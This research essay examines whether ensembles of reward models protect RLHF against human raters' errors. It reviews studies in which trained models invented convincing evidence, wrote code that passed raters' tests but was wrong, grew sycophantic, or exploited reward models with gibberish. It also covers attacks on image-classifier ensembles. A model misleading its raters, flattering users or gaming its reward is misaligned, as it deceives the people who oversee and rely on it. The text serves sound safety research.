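Approval rose in all three cases, while correctness barely changed. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in question difficulty cannot explain the increase. With the first reward, raters were wrong more than half the time after training, although the count treats "I'm not sure" as disagreeing with the model.

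The raters made at least as much effort after the model was trained. They used the full three minutes for reading answers both before and after training, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. The answers had become harder to judge. The model had sometimes invented irrelevant evidence or argued for both answers, but after training it invented more convincing evidence and kept to one side. Its programs also became more tangled. One wrong program passed every test its rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The version from before training passed 58.3% of the full set, and its mistake was easy to find.

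This is transfer in much the same sense as with images. The policy was trained to write programs that pass two simple tests, and its programs often also passed the raters' own tests, which it never saw. With the reward model trained on Chatbot Arena labels, which came from other people judging other kinds of reply, the share of wrong answers that raters approved rose by 23.5 percentage points, about as much as with the reward model built for the task. When the researchers rewarded only verified correctness, correctness improved and this share rose far less, so reinforcement learning by itself does not explain the effect.

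### A dispute over the missing passages

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examine the code and argue that the training was unrealistic. It cut each passage off after about 480 tokens, although passages averaged about 5,000. According to GPT-4o, 86 to 88% of the shortened passages lacked enough information to answer the question. The reward models received no passage. The policy usually could not find the right answer and the reward model could not recognize it, so training could do little except make the arguments more persuasive. When they repeated the training, each policy gave the same letter, A or B, for about 98% of its answers.

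Chandna and colleagues also found, with the original settings, that the learned reward rose while accuracy did not. They then switched to a newer Llama model, let it reason step by step, and gave both the policy and the reward model the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they withheld the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. They tested only the Chatbot Arena reward and did not repeat the human ratings.

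This criticism applies less to the programming results. Training cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that raters found hard to read. But the critics say they would be "somewhat surprised" if this explained most of the effect.

*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They say they withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, because people with little time can't check a long article either. They add that many companies without the largest computing budgets also cut off long texts. The critics answer that Wen and colleagues' paper mentions neither choice, and suspect that both were bugs.

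The criticism casts doubt on whether ordinary training misleads raters this much, but the raters in the experiment did approve more wrong answers, and the criticism helps explain why. Reading a 5,000-token passage takes perhaps 15 minutes, so a rater with three minutes could check little more than a reward model without the passage could. Both can miss the same false claim because they lack the same information, even if the reward model did not learn the mistake from raters' labels. Five reward models without the passage would all have this weakness, and taking their minimum score would probably not remove it.

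Nobody knows how raters would judge the answers after the repaired training. If they approved wrong answers at the same rates as in the original Chatbot Arena experiment, the share of all answers that were wrong but approved would fall from 24% to 20%. Before training, 51% of answers would be wrong and raters would approve 46.7% of those. After training, 28% would be wrong and raters would approve 70.2% of those. Raters would therefore be misled slightly less often overall, even though each wrong answer would be more likely to mislead them.

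### Biases that every reward model can learn

Raters can also reward a wrong answer because it pleases them. The best-studied case is sycophancy, a language model's tendency to agree with what the user already believes. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) used 23 features to describe pairs of replies from a public preference dataset and estimated how each feature affected raters' choices. Other things being equal, raters somewhat preferred replies that matched the user's beliefs, but also preferred truthful ones.

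*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), a more recent analysis of three datasets, found a less consistent bias. The preferred replies were only somewhat more validating on average, ties were common, and the difference varied between datasets. The largest differences often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate, as it is when the user's statement is true.

Optimization can turn even a small bias into a large one. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from the policy that best balances reward against a KL penalty of weight τ:

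new probability of a response ∝ old probability · exp(score / τ)

Suppose 30% of the starting policy's replies agree with a user's false belief, the rest correct it, and raters prefer the agreeing reply 60% of the time. If nothing else affects the scores, a reward model that predicts the raters perfectly gives agreement a lead of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points. With τ at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of agreement by about 58, so 96% of the new policy's replies agree with the false belief. A cautious ensemble of accurate reward models would give the same result.

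Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models score agreement above correction, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. Agreement received the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. As expected, increasing the number of draws in best-of-n made the selected replies more sycophantic on those questions and less so on the others.

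Reward models with different architectures favoured agreement on similar percentages of questions, but not necessarily on the same questions. If five models each favoured agreement on 35% of questions, independently chosen at random, all five would do so on only about 0.5%. The preferences for agreement may also not all come from raters, because a reward model that can't identify the right answer can't reliably reward a correction.

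Confident wording causes a similar problem. According to *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), annotators preferred more assertive text, and assertiveness also affected whether they judged the text to contain errors. Their overall preference scores gave too little weight to factual accuracy and consistency. Wen and colleagues cite other work in which people approved long but flawed answers. The evidence on format is weaker, since the raters whose choices trained Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models showed no overall preference for lists.

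Some of these verdicts may not express a preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often answer without having an opinion, or form one on the spot from the wording of the question. In two datasets, the raters' inconsistency was biased in a particular direction. Leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. An ensemble of reward models could learn such a bias.

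### Exploits that would fool almost nobody

People would immediately reject some high-scoring text. Wen and colleagues mention an earlier language model that learned to maximize ROUGE, a formula that counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary. Its summaries were barely readable. The policy in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* produced meaningless tokens that scored higher than good answers. Each case involved only one scorer, and ROUGE is not a learned model.

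The best example involving several evaluators comes from Rentschler and Roberts, whose policy gained approval from most of its four evaluators by making empty assertions that its answer was correct.

Some exploits of a reward model don't come from the raters' labels. Eisenstein and colleagues trained a policy to summarize Reddit posts, using one of their smallest reward models. A larger reward model gave the policy's summaries an average score of −1.78 when the KL penalty was weak and −0.97 when it was 50 times as strong. Both reward models had been trained on the same preferences, so the labels alone probably don't explain why the small one scored the worse summaries highly.

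Two examples from the same ensemble would together refute the strong claim: a meaningless response that every member approves, and an invented citation that fools some raters but that the ensemble rejects. The weak claim is about how often exploits mislead raters, so a few examples are not enough to test it.

Published examples also overrepresent obvious exploits. Wen and colleagues point out that developers who spot-check a policy are also human and may miss the same errors as the raters.

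### What makes a rater resemble a reward model

In the programming task, Wen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.59 between the raters' verdicts and the two-test reward, almost as high as the 0.63 between two raters. The verdicts' correlation with verified correctness was only 0.49, so the raters agreed more with the reward they were supposed to improve on than with a thorough test.

The raters resembled the ensemble even though they were experienced programmers and could run the code. Skill and tools make a rater different from an ensemble only if the rater uses them to check something the reward models missed. For example, a rater who tries two small inputs repeats what the reward already tested, but one who tries a very large input may find an error that training did not penalize.

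More time should help for the same reason, much as looking longer weakened the effect of altered photographs. The people who set the correct answers to the reading questions had no time limit, and they often disagreed with the three-minute raters. But Wen and colleagues did not vary their raters' time or expertise, so their results cannot show how quickly errors would fall if raters had ten minutes or knew the subject better. They had also dismissed candidates who were careless or agreed blindly with the model, so less carefully chosen raters might be easier to mislead.

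Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that sycophancy is worse when the person who writes a prompt also rates the replies, as on Chatbot Arena, because a user who holds a false belief will tend to prefer replies that agree with it. A separate rater may not hold that belief.

Some answers are also much easier to check than others. Anyone with a calculator can confirm that 13 times 17 is 221, even if a response confidently calls 221 prime. Checking a claim about a character's motives in a long story may require reading most of the story. Raters are more likely to judge such a claim by its tone and fluency, and a reward model without access to the story can only judge it that way.

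### Why another model cannot take the raters' place

Human ratings are expensive, so most studies of ensembles use a substitute for them. *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (2024) optimized against ensembles of three reward models and used GPT-4 to judge the answers. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) used a more varied ensemble than most, with five members each built from a different pretrained network. But a gold model labelled the training data, so the members had no human mistakes to learn.

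An AI judge can make the same mistakes as the ensemble it evaluates. Let c be the error that all the ensemble's members share, and η the judge's own error. Someone who treats the judge's verdict as the truth will measure a shared error of c − η, with

measured variance = Var(c) + Var(η) − 2 · Cov(c, η)

Suppose Var(c) is 1 and the judge's error on every response is exactly 0.8c. The measured variance is then only 0.04, which misses 96% of the true variance. If the judge's errors are instead independent of c, they inflate the measured variance, as noise in human ratings does. The researcher usually doesn't know which case is closer to the truth.

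The second standard that Afrin and Shihab recommend helps most if it is a different kind from the first, such as an exact checker used alongside an AI judge. But even two good standards don't measure how people would respond. An AI judge may approve gibberish that any person would reject, which would overstate the danger to raters, or flag an invented citation that most people would believe, which would understate it.

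### An experiment that would decide the question

The two tasks used by Wen and colleagues would suit a direct test, provided that the policy and the reward models received complete passages and problem descriptions. The labels for the reward models should come from people working under the same time limit as the final raters. Otherwise the reward models may not learn the mistakes that hurried people make. (In the original study, the people whose judgments trained the first reading reward model had no time limit.)

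Researchers would train policies against the minimum score of one, two, four or eight reward models. Half of the ensembles would have members that share a pretrained model and differ only in their random seed. The other half would have members from separate pretraining runs on different text. Each ensemble size would need several selections of members.

The policies being compared must also have been optimized to the same degree. An ensemble's score usually rises more slowly than a single model's, so after the same number of training steps, a policy trained against an ensemble might mislead fewer raters only because it has changed less. With best-of-n sampling, using the same n for every ensemble gives every policy the same KL divergence from the starting policy. With reinforcement learning, researchers could save each policy at intervals and compare versions with the same KL divergence.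 They should also compare policies at the same gain in the ensemble's score, measured in standard deviations of that score under the starting policy, because the minimum of eight scores has a different spread from a single score.

New raters would then judge the responses without knowing which policy produced them. A full set of hidden tests, or several people with unlimited time, would establish which responses were correct. The main measure would be the false-approval rate, the share of wrong responses that raters approve. Researchers should also report the share of all responses that are both wrong and approved, since this is the share that matters to a developer.

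A larger ensemble may produce a more accurate policy, whose remaining errors will tend to be on harder questions. Raters make more mistakes on those questions anyway, so the false-approval rate could rise even if the responses were no more deceptive. The researchers should therefore compare the rates on questions that every policy got wrong. A policy rewarded for verified correctness would show how much the rate changes when the reward contains no human error.

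If the false-approval rate rises with the number of members, the weak claim is true for that task. If it falls, the members mostly share errors that raters notice. The varied ensembles would help show where the errors come from. Pretraining the members separately should cancel some of their own quirks but not errors in the labels, so if the labels are the main source, the rate should be higher with varied members than with similar ones.

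Testing the strong claim requires a different comparison but no further training. Raters would judge each response in a common pool of wrong responses several times. The results would show whether, apart from chance variation, raters approve every response the ensemble accepts at least as often as any it rejects.

None of this would require an unusual amount of rating time. To have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in the false-approval rate from 50% to 60% at the 5% significance level, researchers need just under 400 independent judgments of wrong responses per group. At three minutes each, two groups would take about 39 hours. The full design would take longer because it needs more groups, and more judgments if each rater contributes many, but there is precedent for a longer study, since Wen and colleagues' human study took 150 hours. Some of the raters could judge the same responses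 with no time limit, which would show whether any increase in false approval depends on time pressure.

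## Whether more varied members or outside checks remove shared errors

Variety appears to help both attackers and developers, although their goals are opposed. Attackers want varied substitute models so that their adversarial images transfer to the target model, and developers want varied reward models so that fewer bad responses score well on all of them.

Making an ensemble more varied can make the changes that fool it both rarer and more likely to fool other models. Suppose an attacker could make 90 different changes to a photograph, of which 40 fool only convolutional networks, 40 fool only vision transformers and 10 fool both. If the ensemble consists of two convolutional networks, 50 changes fool both members, but only 10 of those would also fool an unseen transformer. If it has one network of each kind, only 10 changes fool both members, but all 10 would also fool an unseen network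 of either kind. The attacker needs only one such change, so their rarity mainly lengthens the search. A developer optimizing against a varied ensemble of reward models benefits from that rarity only if optimization stops before it finds an output that fools every member.

### Ensembles as a defence for image classifiers

Image researchers tried for years to use this rarity as a defence. Some early attempts combined several weak defences, but such combinations remain weak, according to 2017 work by He and colleagues cited in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). Other researchers trained the members of an ensemble to differ.

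*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (2019) describes one such method, ADP, which trains three small networks with an extra term in the loss that favours different predictions about the classes each network considers less likely. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the ensemble reportedly classified 48.4% of images correctly when an attacker who knew all three networks could change each pixel by 1% of its range. The attack took only ten steps per image. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* reports the results of a more thorough attack on the same networks.

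| Attack | Images still classified correctly |
|---|---|
| As first reported | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts at each image | 7% |
| A different kind of attack on the remaining images | 5% |
| Repeated attempts with that attack | 0% |

Two other ensembles did little better. One gave each member a different yes-or-no question about the image's class. Its accuracy fell from a reported 57% to below 20% once the attackers removed calculations that had made its gradients unreliable, then to below 5% after more attempts. The other took a majority vote among networks that stored their numbers at different levels of precision. One of the simplest attacks available, which targeted the average of the networks' probabilities, cut its accuracy to 1.5%.

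Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, trained members so that their losses would not rise together. If two members' gradients are at right angles, an attack on one may fail against the other, but an attacker who knows both gradients can step in the direction halfway between them. This raises each member's loss by about 71% as much as a step of the same length aimed at that member alone.

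Gradients at right angles may not stop transfer either, since attacks transferred between the five ImageNet classifiers even though their gradients were already nearly at right angles. *TRS* (2021) therefore also trains for a smoother loss, so that the gradient at one point is a better guide to how the loss changes farther away. In a test on handwritten digits, an ensemble trained only for different gradient directions classified 30.7% of images correctly under the fast gradient sign method. With smoothness added, it classified 91.7% correctly.

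*DVERGE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) trains the networks in an ensemble to avoid one another's weaknesses. For example, the method slightly alters a photograph of a truck until an inner layer of the first network represents it much like a photograph of a cat. A person still sees a truck, but the first network probably classifies it as a cat. The other networks then learn to label the altered picture a truck, and the process repeats with each network in the first one's role. Attacks almost stopped transferring between members, with little loss of accuracy on ordinary images.

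But each member learns only to resist images that fool the others, so it can keep weaknesses of its own. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) examines ensembles trained with ADP, DVERGE and TRS. Attacks on one member seldom fooled another, but no member was robust by itself. When the ensemble picked a random member for each image, an attack designed for random selection consistently beat a standard attack, by large margins for DVERGE and TRS.

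Mahmood and colleagues tested more varied members by pairing a vision transformer with a convolutional network and picking one at random for each image. On ImageNet, attacks built on the transformer alone always fooled it and fooled the convolutional network 26.3% of the time. Such attacks should therefore succeed about 63% of the time against the pair. An attack that combined the gradients of both networks succeeded 91.8% of the time on ImageNet, and 74.0% and 84.4% of the time on two other datasets.

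The pair did much better against attackers who could not see inside it. On CIFAR-10, when the attacker had all the training data and built a substitute model from the ensemble's answers, the pair classified 57% of images correctly, 26 percentage points more than a single model. Against an attack that used up to 10,000 queries per image, the gain was 32 to 73 points, depending on the dataset. Some of that gain may come from the random choice of network, which disrupts attacks that learn from repeated answers.

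### A search that knows every member

Reinforcement learning on an ensemble's combined score is closer to the attack that succeeded 91.8% of the time than to a transfer attack. The policy receives only scores, but each score depends on every member. Low transfer between two reward models therefore doesn't show that an ensemble of the two is safe.

An exploit can also get a high score from every member without using a weakness they share. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, one leading model gave high scores to responses that just repeated the prompt, another to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and a third to text without punctuation. A single response with all three flaws might not score well on all three models, since each may penalize the flaws that the others reward. If it did, it would pass the ensemble because of three separate errors, and almost any other rater would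 reject it. Variety makes the surviving exploits more general only when they depend on a common weakness.

A developer can test for both kinds by searching against the whole ensemble on problems with known answers. The search would reward a policy with the ensemble's combined score when the policy's final answer is wrong, and give it no useful reward when the answer is right. ADP's history suggests running this search until the score stops rising, repeating it from several random starts, and trying more than one search method. If the ensemble looks safe after a short run, the search may have been too weak.

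### Members with different origins

Ensemble members with different base models and training text can disagree about errors that come from one pretraining run, as the advantage of pretrain ensembles shows, but they cannot cancel an error that all the base models learned.

*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight public reward models from several families on 967 pairs of responses, each pairing a good response with a deliberately flawed one. Overall, the models picked the good response in 68 to 84% of pairs. When the flawed response left out appropriate caveats, no model picked the good one in more than 77% of pairs, and one did so in only 21%. For one type of broken reasoning, every model picked the good response in at least 87% of pairs. Models from different families thus had difficulty with some of the same types of flaw, though these rates don't show whether they failed on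 the same pairs.

Variety introduced late in training removes fewer shared errors. In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) point out that ensembles and averaged models remain vulnerable when their members share biases. Their method copies parts of one finetuned model into eight "experts", trains them on preference data and merges them into a single reward model. In most comparisons it produced higher gold scores than ensembles of four, but the scores still fell after their peak. All eight experts start from the same parameters, so they can all inherit a bias already present in those parameters. The gold model was also trained on the same preference data, so the experiment cannot reveal the raters' mistakes.

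### Training on responses that exploit the reward model

Adversarial training uses exploits as new training examples. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, a policy searches for responses that the target reward model scores higher than an ordinary response but that a second reward model scores very low. The researchers keep the most extreme cases, pair each with an ordinary response that the target also rates fairly well, and label the ordinary one as preferred. They add about 1,000 of these pairs to the original data, train a new reward model from scratch, and repeat the search.

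Four annotators checked 50 of the pairs for each of three leading reward models, without knowing how the responses were produced. In 100%, 83% and 79% of cases respectively, they preferred the response that the reward model had scored lower, so people could recognize most of these errors. After two rounds of training, the search no longer found such errors, though a different search might. Policies could then train for two to three times as many steps before their results deteriorated. Their best results improved only slightly, and the whole procedure took three times as much computation.

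The method depends on disagreement between two reward models, which had almost no correlation with gold scores on ordinary responses (−0.05) but a strong negative correlation on the exploits (−0.70), where disagreement was extreme. The search can therefore find errors that the second model doesn't share, but the paper acknowledges that it can miss responses that all the reward models wrongly rate highly. If people labelled the exploits instead, training could also address errors that all the models share, provided that people noticed them.

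Even known exploits are not easy to train away. In *HARVE*, finetuning on examples of the targeted flaws raised the rate at which reward models preferred the good response by only about 7 percentage points on average. A direct edit raised it by 21. These reward models compute a score by multiplying a list of internal features by a list of weights. The researchers measured how the features differed between flawed and good responses in pairs that had fooled the model, then reduced the weights in those directions:

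new weights = old weights − α · (part of the old weights that lies along the measured directions)

With α at 1, those directions no longer affect the score. The edit can remove a flaw only when examples of it are available, and optimizing a policy may expose flaws that nobody has listed.

### Allowing for errors that no member shows

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, do not need a member to reveal an error. They consider every possible reward function that has a correlation of r with the learned score on the starting policy's behaviour, and look for the policy that does best under the least favourable one. If the true reward is one of these functions, and the new policy does nothing that the starting policy would never do, then

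gain in true reward ≥ r · s − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − s²)

Here s is the rise in the average learned score. Both the score and the true reward are measured in units of their standard deviation under the starting policy. χ² measures how far the policy has moved from the starting policy, and it grows much faster than KL when a policy makes very rare responses common.

Applied to best-of-n with normally distributed scores, χ² is n²/(2n − 1) − 1, and the formula guarantees the following gains.

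| Draws | Guaranteed gain if r = 0.9 | Guaranteed gain if r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.72 | 0.38 |
| 16 | 0.70 | −0.22 |
| 64 | −0.10 | −1.98 |

A negative number means that the true reward could fall, but won't necessarily. Even with a correlation of 0.9, the guarantee is lost by 64 draws. The guarantee is this weak because it must cover every error compatible with the correlation, including errors that all members of an ensemble share.

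The guarantee also depends on how r is estimated. A developer would probably estimate it by comparing scores with raters' verdicts, so "true reward" would mean the verdict. Suppose the score has a correlation of 0.9 with the verdict, the verdict has a correlation of 0.78 with true quality, and the score contains no information about quality that the verdict lacks. The score's correlation with quality is then about 0.7. With 16 draws, a correlation of 0.9 is high enough to guarantee that raters will be more satisfied, but 0.7 is too low to guarantee that the responses will be better.

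### Why the raters' errors remain

Raters might prefer confident answers because those answers are better, or they might prefer them by mistake. If the raters give identical labels in both cases, reward models trained from the same base models on those labels will also be identical, as will their disagreements, the exploits found by comparing them and their correlation with the raters' verdicts. Any method that uses only this information must produce the same policy in both cases, so it cannot correct the mistaken preference in one without also overriding the sound preference in the other.

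Varied members could still help by accident. Suppose raters tend to prefer a confident but false claim that 221 is prime. A reward model built on a base model that is strong at arithmetic may not learn this preference, and a conservative ensemble that includes it might give the claim a low score. But this reward model would predict the raters' choices less accurately than the other members, so a developer who selects members by their accuracy on held-out labels would tend to drop it.

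### Checks from outside

An exact verifier can distinguish the two worlds because it does not rely on the raters' opinion. Few tasks allow such a check, and a verifier covers only what it tests, so one that tests only the final answer can accept a bad argument. A verifier can also be uninformative when the policy is weak. Afrin and Shihab tried programming problems with automatic tests, but none of their language model's programs passed, so they had no correct programs to compare with the wrong ones.

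Experts can help where no exact check exists. Two attorneys wrote or revised the legal questions and good responses in *HARVE*, and law students under attorney supervision reviewed the flawed versions. Reviewers with legal training can detect an unsupported legal authority that an ordinary rater would accept. Expert labels correct some rater errors, but not those that experts and ordinary raters both make.

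An AI assistant that points out flaws could help ordinary raters in the same way, unless it misses the same flaws as the reward models. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, when the exploits targeted the reward model Llama-Nemotron 70B, people sided against the exploit in 83% of pairs, but the AI judge Llama 405B did so in only 24%. The judge's figure was lowered somewhat by a rule that it had to give the same verdict with the responses in both orders, but another AI judge, DeepSeek-R1, reached 71% under the same rule. A rater who trusted Llama 405B might have approved exploits that she would have rejected alone.

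### Measuring quality twice

With a second standard, Afrin and Shihab can remove the noise that makes a single one misleading. Let e be the ensemble's error and η₁ and η₂ the errors of the standards, all averaging zero. Measured against the first standard, the ensemble's error appears to be e − η₁, and against the second, e − η₂. The average product of the two is

Var(e) − Cov(e, η₁) − Cov(e, η₂) + Cov(η₁, η₂)

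If the standards' errors are unrelated to the ensemble's error and to each other, the last three terms are zero and only the true variance remains. In simulations where these conditions held, the estimate stayed within 0.002 of the true value of 0.625, however noisy the standards were.

The conditions fail if both standards are groups of similar raters. In the earlier illustration with five reward models, e had a variance of 0.7, of which 0.25 was rater error. Both groups would make that error too, so the calculation would give 0.7 − 0.25 − 0.25 + 0.25, or 0.45. The correction would remove the raters' random noise, but the result would also leave out their shared error. Pairing raters with an exact verifier would also give 0.45. The verifier alone would give the correct value of 0.7, so a developer who has one should not pair it with a standard that shares the ensemble's errors.

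Afrin and Shihab also use the estimate to compute a certificate, which is an upper limit on how far a selected response's score can exceed its quality, ignoring any constant added to the scores of all responses to the same prompt. They cancel such constants by comparing two solutions to each problem, then add an allowance for sampling error. They tested this on school mathematics problems, with exact answers as one standard and a separate reward model as the other.

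With 80 pairs of solutions, the certificate was uninformative in all 855 cases examined. The typical estimate of the variance was 0.017, but the allowance was about 0.61. The allowance shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs, so reducing it 36-fold, to the size of the estimate, would take about 1,300 times as many pairs, or roughly 100,000. An exact verifier could easily check that many, but human raters who spent three minutes on each solution would need 10,000 hours.

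More pairs might not be enough. Besides the variance, the main version of the limit contains a term equal to

(largest possible error / 3) · log(number of candidates / accepted chance of failure)

With two candidates and a 5% chance of failure, this term alone is 1.23 times the largest possible error, so the limit would not rule out any possible error even if the developer knew the variance exactly. The paper's tighter version may do better. A small variance is also weak protection against rare exploits. If every reward model overrates one response in 1,000 by a full point, the variance rises by only about 0.001, but a policy that learns to write such responses can produce them for every prompt.
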